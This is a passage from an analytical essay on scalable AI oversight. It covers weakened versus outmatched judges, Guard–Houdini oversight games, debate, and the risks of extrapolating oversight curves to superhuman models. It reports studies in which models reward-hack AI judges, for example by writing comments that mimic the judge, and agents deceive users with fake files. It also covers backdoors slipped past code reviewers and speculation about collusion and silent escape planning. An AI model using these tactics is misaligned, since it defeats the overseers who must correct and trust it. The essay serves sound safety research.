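| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 94.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% |

GPT-OSS's lead over Llama 70B at 4,096 tokens could be due to chance on both MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, so those changes of leader are uncertain. But on GSM8K, Llama 70B clearly led at 256 tokens, and GPT-OSS clearly led from 1,024. On GPQA-Diamond, the small Llama model's lead at 512 tokens and the large one's lead at 1,024 were both statistically significant.

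The number of Elo points gained from doubling the tokens varies with the model and the problems. Scores can be converted to Elo by treating each problem as an opponent and each correct answer as a win. On GSM8K, going from 256 to 512 tokens raised Llama 70B from 62.4% to 76.6%, a gain of about 118 points, and GPT-OSS from 48.6% to 79.2%, a gain of about 242. On MATH-500, Llama 70B gained about 223 points from the same doubling, nearly twice its gain on GSM8K. An exchange rate measured for one model on one set of problems would therefore be wrong for the other model and for the other problems.

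Much of this variation may come from how long the models' answers are. Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted a model as wrong when it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. Llama 8B led on GPQA-Diamond with 21.2%, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so running out of tokens probably lowered the models' scores a lot. As with Jin and colleagues' audio curve, a model that would have been right a moment later gets no credit. Forcing every model to answer at the limit might change the ranking.

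The researchers also compared the models on only the problems that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still led on GSM8K and GPQA-Diamond, but Qwen-3 32B, whose long answers often ran past the limit, now led on MATH-500. This comparison confirms some of the leaders at the largest budget, but it can't confirm the reversals because few problems had four finished answers at the smallest budgets.

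More tokens sometimes appeared to make models do worse. After excluding unfinished answers, Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that models solved 3% to 19% of the problems at one budget but failed them at some larger one. Usually only one of the four models did this on any particular problem. Such failures shouldn't happen on a common scale, where a larger budget raises the chance of success on every problem.

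Some of these losses may come from small differences between runs instead of from excessive reasoning. The budget capped the answer's length, and the models always chose the likeliest next token. A model that doesn't know its cap should therefore write the same answer under every cap long enough to fit it. If it finished correctly within 512 tokens, it should do so again with 1,024.

These models solved problems rather than judging others' answers. The smallest token budgets probably hurt solvers more than judges, because a solver that runs out of tokens has no answer, while a judge can give a one-word verdict at any time. But reversals occur among judges too. In the test by Laddha and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B led Qwen2.5-7B under the small budget and trailed it under the large one, which could not happen if the extra tokens added the same number of Elo points to both.

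### When no amount of time is enough

A conversion can also fail because the weaker judge never catches up. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) designed the GPQA questions to be "Google-proof", so that skilled people from other fields would struggle to answer them even with web access. A physicist may look up every term in an organic chemistry question and still not know which reaction will occur.

Suppose that this physicist levels off at 40%, however long she searches, and that a chemist with no time limit gets 70%. Researchers can shorten the chemist's time until he also scores 40%, so they can express his handicap in rating points. They can't raise the physicist to 70% by giving her more search time. She could spend three years studying chemistry, but that would change her ability rather than her time budget for one judgment.

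Guedes de Souza and Panisson found a similar group of problems for AI solvers. All four models failed on 13.6% of the MATH-500 problems and 10.1% of the GPQA-Diamond questions at every budget. A budget above 4,096 tokens might have helped with some of them, especially for Qwen-3 32B, which still ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions at that limit.

Human experts failed to catch up with a model in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments. People and AI models had up to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, to get the best score on a research problem. They chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate AI model wrote the code. On each of four tasks for which the paper plots scores against cost, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human expert at lower cost, and the expert did not draw level at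 any spending in the observed range. Over the whole test, a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and a human run $9,123.

Each expert had up to 120 hours, but every human run ended before then because the chip hours ran out. The human results varied widely, and Jaffe and Sherburn saw no clear evidence that a larger chip budget would have put the best experts ahead.

But someone who couldn't have designed an experiment may still be able to judge it, for example by noticing that its result is a fluke. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs checked how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to make that check. So an expert who loses to a model at research could still be useful as its judge.

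TasteVal also converts skill into a resource, in this case compute, and has problems that a conversion between minutes and Elo would share. If an expert needs 40 chip hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The method can't separate models whose scores all fall below the expert's first submission, because they all receive the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare weak models with a reference model closer to their level, then multiply by the ratios between references to convert the results to the human scale. The ratio between two references varied up to ninefold across tasks.

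The choice of unit also affects how fast models seem to improve. The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear sign of speeding up. Once a curve flattens, a slightly better score takes much more time to reach, so a small lead looks large when measured in time. The invented judge Ana went from 50% to 88% accuracy in her first four minutes, then needed four more to reach 92%.

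### The same 20 minutes against better work

Even a conversion that works today may not work for the next generation of models, because the time needed to check an answer depends on the answer. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects such as animations, floor plans and games. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with a professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The researchers asked them to take at most 20 minutes, and they took 11.4 on average. Comparisons between two AI results had a limit of 30 minutes and took 17.4 on average.

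The evaluators could be quick because the work was often plainly bad. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of the eight minutes the client had asked for. Evaluators could stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as AI work becomes more complex and comes closer to meeting the brief.

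If they are right, the same time limit will correspond to a larger gap as agents improve. A 20-minute limit hardly restricts an evaluator who needs 11 minutes. If better work takes 40 minutes to check, that limit gives her half the time she needs, but a conversion table based on the older work would still show almost no loss. The researchers did not measure this change, since their times come from one group of agents. An experimenter could measure it by giving the same evaluators unlimited time with work from older and newer agents, and recording how long they need to reach equal accuracy on each.

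## Does weakening the judge show what happens when the model gets stronger?

A time limit widens the gap by making the judge worse, whereas AI progress makes the model better. Suppose a two-minute limit lowered a judge's general Elo by exactly 200 points. An experimenter could measure how much accuracy the judge lost under the limit, but the same judge, with plenty of time, might lose more or less accuracy against a model that had gained 200 points.

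### Two slopes

The lines that Engels and colleagues fitted to their oversight games show when the two losses are equal. On their rising parts, the slopes are m_G for the Guard (the overseer) and m_H for Houdini (the overseen model). If their general Elos are g_G and g_H, the Guard's lead in the game is

L = c + m_G g_G − m_H g_H,

where c is a constant for that game, and L gives the Guard's chance of winning through the Elo formula.

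Weakening the Guard by x general points lowers L by m_G x, and strengthening Houdini by x points lowers it by m_H x. Both changes widen the gap by x, but they do equal damage only if the slopes are equal. This is easier to see if we write Houdini's general Elo as the Guard's plus the gap, g_G + Δ. The lead is then

L = c + (m_G − m_H) g_G − m_H Δ.

If the slopes are equal, the middle term disappears and success depends only on the gap. Otherwise, success also depends on the Guard's ability, so two pairs of players with the same gap can get different results.

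For example, suppose a Guard and a Houdini each win half of their games, and the general gap between them then grows by 200 points.

| Slopes | Guard weakened by 200 | Houdini strengthened by 200 | 100 points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| m_G = 1, m_H = 0 | 24% | 50% | 36% |
| m_G = 0, m_H = 1 | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| m_G = 1, m_H = 0.5 | 24% | 36% | 30% |
| m_G = 1, m_H = 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |

If only the Guard's ability matters, weakening the judge cuts success from 50% to 24%. The experimenter may then conclude that oversight is about to fail, although stronger models would change nothing. If only Houdini's ability matters, weakening the judge has no effect on success, so the experimenter gets no warning that a better model would cut it to 24%.

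An experimenter who knew both slopes could correct for the difference. For example, if m_G = 1 and m_H = 0.5, taking 100 points from the judge weakens oversight as much as giving the model 200. But you can't estimate m_H from a time–accuracy curve, because the model stays the same.

Measuring both slopes requires at least two judges and two models, with every judge facing every model. Suppose again that the slopes are 1 and 0.5, and that a judge and a model both rated 1000 are evenly matched. That judge wins 36% of the time against a model rated 1200, but a judge rated 1200 wins 50% of the time against a model rated 1400, although the gap is 200 points in both cases. In a study with people, two time limits could replace the two judges.

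### Opposite slopes in debate and code review

The flat debater line and rising judge line in the Debate game came from questions that invite common misconceptions. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on long stories and artificial logic puzzles. Both lines were mostly flat on BoolQ, a fourth collection with yes-or-no questions about short passages. Weakening the judge would therefore exaggerate the harm from stronger debaters on the first three collections. On BoolQ, neither a weaker judge nor stronger debaters would matter much within the tested range.

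The flat line for debaters depends on the two debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues point out that more advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and then the honest side would no longer cancel out the dishonest side's greater skill.

Backdoor Code has the opposite slopes, steep for Houdini and nearly flat for the Guard, so an experiment that replaced the code reviewer with a less able model would miss most of the danger from a stronger programmer. A reviewer with only five seconds per program would surely do worse, though, since reading code takes time.

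But Houdini's slope is steep because stronger models produced more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. To win, Houdini has to produce a working backdoor within five attempts and then get it past the Guard. The Guards were just as likely to catch a working backdoor when a stronger model had written it.

Houdini's success rate is therefore the product of two probabilities:

P(Houdini wins) = P(the backdoor works) × P(the Guard misses it, given that it works).

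Suppose the Guard always misses 30% of working backdoors. A weak model that produces a working backdoor 40% of the time wins 12% of its games. A stronger model that produces one 80% of the time wins 24%, a gain of about 146 Elo points. Even a model whose backdoors always worked would win only 30%, a gain of another 53 Elo points. Someone who extended the steep line between the first two models would predict ever more successful attacks, even though most of the possible gain had already happened.

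The Guard's task also stayed the same in this example, since it caught 70% of the working backdoors in each case. The probability that the Guard misses a working backdoor is the more useful number for a study of judges, and in these games it did not depend on the attacker's strength. But the backdoors were often obvious to humans, so less obvious ones might give a different result.

### Stronger debaters before the same judge

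In 2024, Kenton and colleagues varied the strength of the debaters while keeping the same judge, Gemini Pro 1.5. The five debaters were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and a version of Pro 1.5 that wrote four arguments and picked the most persuasive. Each debater gave a single opening argument.

The researchers gave every debater one Elo rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. When a model debates itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the difference between these two ratings. If the rating for the correct answer is 100 points higher, accuracy is 64%. If a better model gains 200 points in both roles, accuracy is still 64%. Accuracy rises only if the model improves more at arguing the correct answer than at arguing the wrong one.

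All five debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. On tasks where only the debaters could see a source text, this advantage appeared to grow slightly as the debaters got stronger, and the judge became more accurate. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, stronger debaters made little difference. The researchers called the overall effect relatively small.

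The same study also varied the judge, with Pro 1.5 as the debater. Weakening the judge generally lowered accuracy, while strengthening the debaters left it unchanged or raised it slightly, even though both changes widen the gap.

This comparison is limited because none of the five debaters was more able than the judge, so better debaters only narrowed the judge's lead. Results were somewhat similar when the judge was Pro 1.0, which is less able than some of the debaters. All these models are now far behind the best systems, and the debaters' training had encouraged honesty, which may have made them poor advocates for wrong answers.

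Limiting an AI judge's reasoning also had a different effect from using a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues prompted judges to reason step by step before answering, accuracy fell or did not change significantly. They suspect that when weaker judges work through a question themselves, they make less use of the debaters' better reasoning. Limiting a judge's reasoning might then make it more accurate, because it would rely more on a stronger model that happens to be right.

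### What a better critic adds

In most real oversight, the judge has to decide whether a model's own answer is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this with a proposer that answers a programming or logic problem and a critic that agrees or disagrees. The same model plays both parts, and a weaker model judges. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

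The score is macro-F1, which weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything a strong model writes.

| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
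| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |

The gap in solving ability between a model and its judge doesn't predict how much a critic helps the judge. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B both solved about 9 percentage points more problems than their judges, but a critic clearly helped only the Qwen judge. With a simpler prompt, that judge's gain fell to 7.3 points but was still significant. A critic also helped a lot in the two pairs with the widest gaps, although those pairs worked on logic puzzles and the other three on code.

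Critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked their objections. The judges that benefited did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct debate verdicts that the researchers reviewed. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed, but with one it did so in only 16% to 31%, and tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

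A stronger model can therefore make oversight both harder and easier. Its wrong answers may look more convincing, but it also finds faults better when it plays the critic. Limiting the judge's time doesn't improve the critic, and may leave the judge unable to try out a critic's counterexample. Judges with two minutes might then gain nothing from the better critics that a stronger model could provide.

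This study can't supply the two slopes, because each judge saw only one debater. Five pairs are also too few to separate the effect of the critic's skill from everything else that differs between the models.

### Larger agents and smaller judges

In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had every judge assess every agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks with tools. The judges had to detect when an agent had deceived its user, for example by creating a fake file instead of admitting failure. The agents and the judges were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, which gives 16 pairs. For each size of agent, the researchers used 200 records with deception and 200 without.

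Ordinary language-model judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents and 62% to 71% about the largest, depending on the prompt. Guessing gives 50%, so the midpoint of the range fell from 63% to 33% of the way from chance to a perfect score. Smaller judges also did worse than larger ones. In this setting, strengthening the agent and weakening the judge both seem to reduce accuracy, so weakening the judge would at least show the direction of the change correctly.

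The researchers think that larger agents fooled the judges with more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. But in another experiment, they found that elaborate deceptions were easier to detect than simple omissions because they left more traces. If stronger agents choose more elaborate lies, those traces may offset some of their advantage in deceiving judges.

Accuracy fell as agents got stronger on some tasks but not on others. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged all the agents on the deception tasks, its accuracy fell steadily, from 71.3% for the 7-billion-parameter agent to 63.2% for the 72-billion one. On VitaBench, which tests whether agents respect users' requirements when ordering food or booking travel, the same judge scored 60.9% and 59.3% on those two agents but did much better on more advanced ones, with 72.2% for GPT-4o and 74.4% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. A better agent may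 make different mistakes, some of which may be easier to spot.

The labels used to score the judges are also less certain than an answer key. Three leading models examined each record three times, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. A judge that disagreed with this majority counted as wrong, even if the majority had misjudged a skilful deception.

Zhou and colleagues designed their own method to depend less on the judge's ability. The judge answers simple factual questions about the record, such as the start date of a hotel booking, and a separate program checks whether these facts satisfy the user's conditions. The method's accuracy was 91% to 96% for agents of all sizes and varied little between judges. The slopes therefore depend on the method of oversight as well as on the models, and a curve measured with unaided judges may not apply to judges who have this kind of tool.

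### Training against a judge

The experiments so far tested models that had no chance to learn what their judge would accept. During training, a model can learn to win approval for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. Training is a harder test for the judge, because even a modest weakness can do great damage once the model has found it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) that this problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the model being trained. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy solved slightly fewer problems than the judge at first but soon overtook it.

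Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while its verdicts matched the truth less and less, and eventually the policy's accuracy fell too. The policy learned tricks, such as writing comments that seemed to come from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Adding a critic, played by the same policy, kept the judge's verdicts stable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

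The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible reply to fewer than 50 words, which resembles a short time budget. The policy exploited the weaker judge faster, and one critique protected the judge less well. When the policy could also answer the critique, the policy's accuracy was close to what it had been with the normal judge and one critique.

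This supports part of the claim, since weakening the judge made exploitation worse. But Kenton and colleagues did not train policies of different strength against the same judge, so the experiment gives no separate estimate of what a stronger model would do. Changes in the policy during training can't replace that comparison, because in the later stages without a critic the policy got better at winning approval but worse at mathematics.

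The weaker judge also changed what the critic learned. With the normal judge, the critic often correctly pointed out steps that the answer had skipped, though it also raised trivial objections. With the weaker judge and no reply to the critique, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the answer had misread the problem. The two-slope formula assumes that weakening the Guard leaves Houdini's rating unchanged, but when the model trains against its judge, weakening the judge can also change the model.

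### Judges and models varied together

Wang (2026) set out to test whether the gap or the judge alone determines how fast and how far a model exploits its judge, in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* The idea that the gap determines this comes partly from Kenton and colleagues' claim and partly from the oversight games. But in those games' formula, success depends on the gap alone only when the two slopes are equal.

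Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. Before training, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. The judges saw a problem and an answer but no answer key, and had to say, without any reasoning, whether the final answer was correct. The models' reward was higher the more strongly the judge leaned towards yes.

Both models trained against four judges. The smaller model also trained against three more, and the larger one against a judge smaller than itself. This makes 12 combinations of model and judge, each with two to four training runs. In 11 of the combinations, the judge had at least as many parameters as the model.

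Even a judge that was much larger than the model made simple mistakes. One problem asked for the total number of pictures drawn by three people, who had drawn 5, 8 and 28. The model worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

Wang measured exploitation by the rise in the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted:

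h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀).

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FPR₀ is its value before training. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at first and 86% later, h is about 0.8, because the rate has risen four-fifths of the way from 27% to 100%. Wang recorded how many training steps h took to reach 0.5, and also the plateau, which is the average of h between steps 101 and 150.

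| Judge | 0.5B model: steps to h = 0.5 | 0.5B model: plateau | 1.5B model: steps to h = 0.5 | 1.5B model: plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19 | 0.975 | 21 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39 | 0.834 | 46 | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 0.816 | 37 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 192 | 0.374 | 90 | 0.414 |

Before running most of these combinations, Wang chose two comparisons in which the judge's lead over the model and the judge's own quality pointed in opposite directions. (Wang calls the judge's lead the "gap", whereas here the gap is the model's lead over the judge.) The measure of this lead was

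logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

AUC is the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, and accuracy is the model's share of correct answers before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844 on the smaller model's answers, which gives a lead of 1.69 + 0.71, or 2.40. The 7-billion judge had a lead of 1.49 over the larger model. Yet the smaller model exploited the 3-billion judge about 3.5 times sooner, after 26 steps instead of 90, and the plateau was twice as high. The lead therefore does not by itself determine how long a judge holds out.

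In the other comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge led the smaller model by 1.76 and lasted 19 steps, while the 3-billion-parameter judge led the larger model by 0.99 and lasted 37. As in the first comparison, the better judge lasted longer even though it had a smaller lead over its model.

The table also allows a rough comparison between weakening the judge and strengthening the model. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 1.5-billion one raised the plateau by 0.60 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger. Tripling the model's size changed the plateau by at most 0.16, and the larger model had the lower plateau against three of the four judges. In these runs, using a weaker judge to estimate the effect of a stronger model would have greatly overstated the harm.

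It is less clear whether the larger model exploits the judge faster. Against the 7-billion judge, it seems to have reached h = 0.5 in half the time, but the smaller model's figure of 192 steps is an extrapolation because three of its four runs ended before reaching that level. At the lower threshold of h = 0.3, the two models took nearly the same time, 49 and 45 steps. Against the 3-billion Qwen judge, the larger model was slower at both thresholds.

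Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to have lower plateaus. The rank correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the plateau and the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang could not formally separate the two explanations. The judge's lead is its AUC on another scale minus a fixed amount for each model, so with only two models, the two measures rarely order the combinations differently. Neither measure was clearly correlated with speed.

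A judge's size did not reliably predict its quality. Within each model family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. But against the smaller model, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

Only one combination had a judge smaller than the model. The 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge reached a plateau of 0.980 against the larger model, compared with 0.965 for the 1.5-billion Qwen2.5 judge. Wang saw no sign that the wider gap made oversight worse, but a plateau of 0.965 left almost no room for it to get worse. The small judge solved 58.5% of the test problems and the model solved 61%, so the judge was only slightly weaker at this task.

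Wang's results agree with Kenton and colleagues' on the effect of a weaker judge, but they conflict with the word "precisely", because the models also exploited judges much larger than themselves. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and 47% later. Neither study trained models of different strengths against a judge clearly weaker than all of them, which is the situation a time limit is supposed to imitate.

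## Can these curves be extended to models far beyond human ability?

The weakest and strongest models in the oversight games differed by 274 general Elo points, so the success rates that Engels and colleagues give for a 400-point gap are already extrapolations. Most of the evidence comes from much smaller gaps. The 14 models form 91 pairings in which Houdini has the higher general rating, but Houdini leads by 200 points or more in only eight of them and by more than 250 in only two. The 400-point figures also assume that ratings keep rising, but in the counting game they levelled off once models played perfectly.

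### Where the leading models stand now

New models have since been rated far above those in the games. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 1,527. That is 150 points above the strongest model in the games and 424 above the weakest, if old and new scores are comparable.

Arena scores from different dates are only roughly comparable because the site has changed how it turns votes into scores, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In July 2025, Arena tightened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and gave less weight to frequent match-ups. In September 2025, it began excluding people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026, it added votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. People tend to ask longer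 and harder questions in these chats.

Some of the 14 models have changed order in the rankings. In early 2025, Llama 3.1 8B was rated 45 points above Gemini Pro, with margins of error between 3 and 5 points on the two ratings. In November 2026, it ranked six places below Gemini Pro. The margins of error covered chance variation in the votes, but not changes in who votes, what they ask or how the site processes the results.

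The score gaps between the leading models may also have shrunk relative to their differences in ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 joined the leaderboard in February 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September, yet they are only one point apart. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast over roughly the same period as they had before. Visitors who judge everyday chat may no longer notice such improvements. If so, a 400-point gap on today's leaderboard could represent a larger difference in ability than it did in 2025.

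### Where a time–accuracy curve ends

A time–accuracy curve can't extend to superhuman models, however many judges take part. It covers only the range from chance to the accuracy judges reach without a time limit, and every point on it comes from human judges answering questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. If a model's proof were too hard for anyone to check, judges might stay near 50% at every time limit, but nobody could score their answers.

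A far more able model could also push the judge's accuracy below chance by making the wrong answer look right. On two-option questions, accuracy might fall to 30% or 10%. A very short time limit can't reproduce this, because a judge who has no time to read an argument can't be misled by it. The judge's accuracy at the shortest time limits is therefore not a lower bound on accuracy when overseeing such a model.

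### Fits that agree until the data end

The Elo formula, by contrast, gives a success rate for any gap, including gaps nobody has tested. Suppose a Guard wins half of its games against a Houdini of equal general ability, and every extra point of general gap puts the Guard one more point behind in the game. The table compares three ways this decline might continue after 274 points.

| General gap | Decline continues | Decline stops at 274 | Decline doubles after 274 |
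|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 36% | 36% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 274 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 400 | 9% | 17% | 5% |
| 700 | 1.7% | 17% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 17% | 0.005% |

No measurement at gaps up to 274 points, however precise, could distinguish these three curves. At 1,000 points, the Guard would win one game in about 317 on the first curve, one in six on the second, and one in about 20,000 on the third. The decline could stop if Houdini's skill reaches a plateau, as in tic-tac-toe, or speed up if more capable models discover a new way to deceive.

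Even if the decline continues in a straight line, a small error in its slope matters more as the gap grows. If the true slope is anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, the success rate at a 200-point gap is between 20% and 28%. At 1,000 points, it is between 0.1% and 1%, a tenfold range.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* contains a real example of diverging fits. It estimates how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves problems without writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). The paper measures this with a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model has an estimated 50% chance of completing. The researchers calculated it by fitting a falling S-shaped curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. But GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the benchmarks had too few long tasks to show where the model starts to fail.

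The fitted horizon for short-answer tasks was 150 minutes. When the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them, the horizon fell to about 19 minutes. We can compare the curves at other task lengths using the two published slopes.

| Length of task | Real benchmarks only | With ten imaginary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
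| 1 minute | 80% | 84% |
| 5 minutes | 72% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 37% | 10% |

The curves differ by 4 percentage points for short tasks and by 27 for tasks that take 16 hours. The researchers considered it implausible that the model could do very long tasks without written reasoning. One commenter objected that, based on the existing results, the model might well succeed on around half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. Settling the disagreement would require testing the model on real tasks of that length.

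### The case for extrapolating

Some extrapolations in machine learning have worked over large ranges. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. If a loss curve can hold over a 10,000-fold increase in computing power, perhaps an oversight curve can hold over a few hundred more Elo points.

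But OpenAI had unusually favorable conditions. It trained the smaller models by the same method as the large one, and loss is an average over a vast number of predictions about fixed text. The 14 models in the oversight games came from five companies with different training methods, and a Houdini tries to exploit any weakness in the Guard. A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes in particular skills. The GPT-4 report describes a task on which larger models had done worse because they judged a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known at the time. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the curve from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

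*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) addresses such changes in neural scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or computing power. It fits curves made of several sections that are nearly straight on logarithmic axes and joined by smooth bends. These curves describe many results better than a single straight line does. However, researchers can't predict where a sharp bend will come, or how steep the next section will be, from measurements that end well before the bend. The double ReLU curve in the oversight games has the same limitation, since its upper plateau can't be estimated from models that are all still on the rising part.

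Another argument is that a rough estimate is better than none when someone has to decide how much safety margin to leave. Engels and colleagues propose estimating the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI, which they call the Compton constant. In a story they consider apocryphal, the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test after he and his colleagues estimated the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000. Experts disagree widely about the Compton constant for AI, so even an imprecise measurement might narrow the range.

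This argument can justify caution when every plausible curve leads to the same decision. At a gap of 1,000 points, the three invented curves give success rates of 17%, 0.3% and 0.005%, all too low to rely on the overseer. The argument doesn't work for showing that a system is safe, because an error in the predicted gap can greatly change the failure rate. A Guard predicted to be 1,600 points ahead in the game would fail about once in 10,000 games. If the prediction is 400 points too high, the Guard fails about once in 1,000 games, and if it is 800 points too high, about once in 100.

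A long chain of nested oversight would still require extending the curves beyond the data, even though each model oversees one that is only slightly more able. Researchers have plenty of data on small gaps, but only from models rated between 1103 and 1377, and the later steps of the chain would pair two models far above this range. A small gap has the same effect at every level only if the Guard and Houdini slopes are equal.

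For example, suppose a Guard wins 90% of its games against a slightly stronger Houdini, a lead of 382 points in the game. Both models then gain 1,000 general points, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. If Houdini's slope is steeper than the Guard's by 0.5, the Guard loses 500 points of its lead and wins only 34% of the time. If the Guard's slope is steeper by 0.5, it wins 99.4% of the time. Extending the chain to stronger models therefore means extrapolating this difference in slopes, even if every gap in the chain is small.

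Errors shared between steps create a different difficulty. Suppose every overseer in a chain catches 95% of flaws and misses the same 5%. If flaws occur at random, this overlap makes the chain more likely to succeed. But a model that looks for weaknesses can find the shared 5% and exploit it at every step. The 95% catch rate measured on ordinary flaws then no longer predicts how well the chain will work, and adding overseers who miss the same flaws wouldn't help.

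Stronger models may also have strategies that weaker ones can't use. Some oversight methods rely on reading a model's written reasoning, which works best if the model can't carry out a plan without writing it down. Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra solved 55%. On a set of causal reasoning questions, their scores were 44% and 100%. A monitor tested on models like GPT-5.5 may never have been tested on a model that could work out a complicated deception without writing it down.

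It is less clear how much danger this creates. One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* argued that even a few minutes' worth of silent planning would be enough for a model to consider how to escape. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes' worth was too little to plan an escape past good monitors, but found the trend extremely concerning. The oversight games don't show which commenter is right, because the researchers prompted older models to deceive and measured only the tricks those models could use.

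### How fitted trends have held up

METR's time horizons are among the best-known fitted trends in AI. METR estimates how long skilled people take on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then finds the task length at which each AI model succeeds half the time, and plots this horizon against the model's release date. A two-hour horizon refers to the time people take, and the model often finishes much faster.

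In early 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR recalculated the trend with more tasks, and the result depends heavily on where the data start. In that update, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, before correcting an error in its analysis in March. The table extends each trend from that 320-minute estimate.

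| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon one year later | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 197 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | about 1,600 hours |

After two years, the fastest trend gives a horizon 23 times as long as the slowest. One could argue that recent data are more relevant, or that a trend based on a few recent models is less reliable. We can't tell from the models' past horizons which argument is right. The choice of tasks also affected the trend, as the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks instead of 131.

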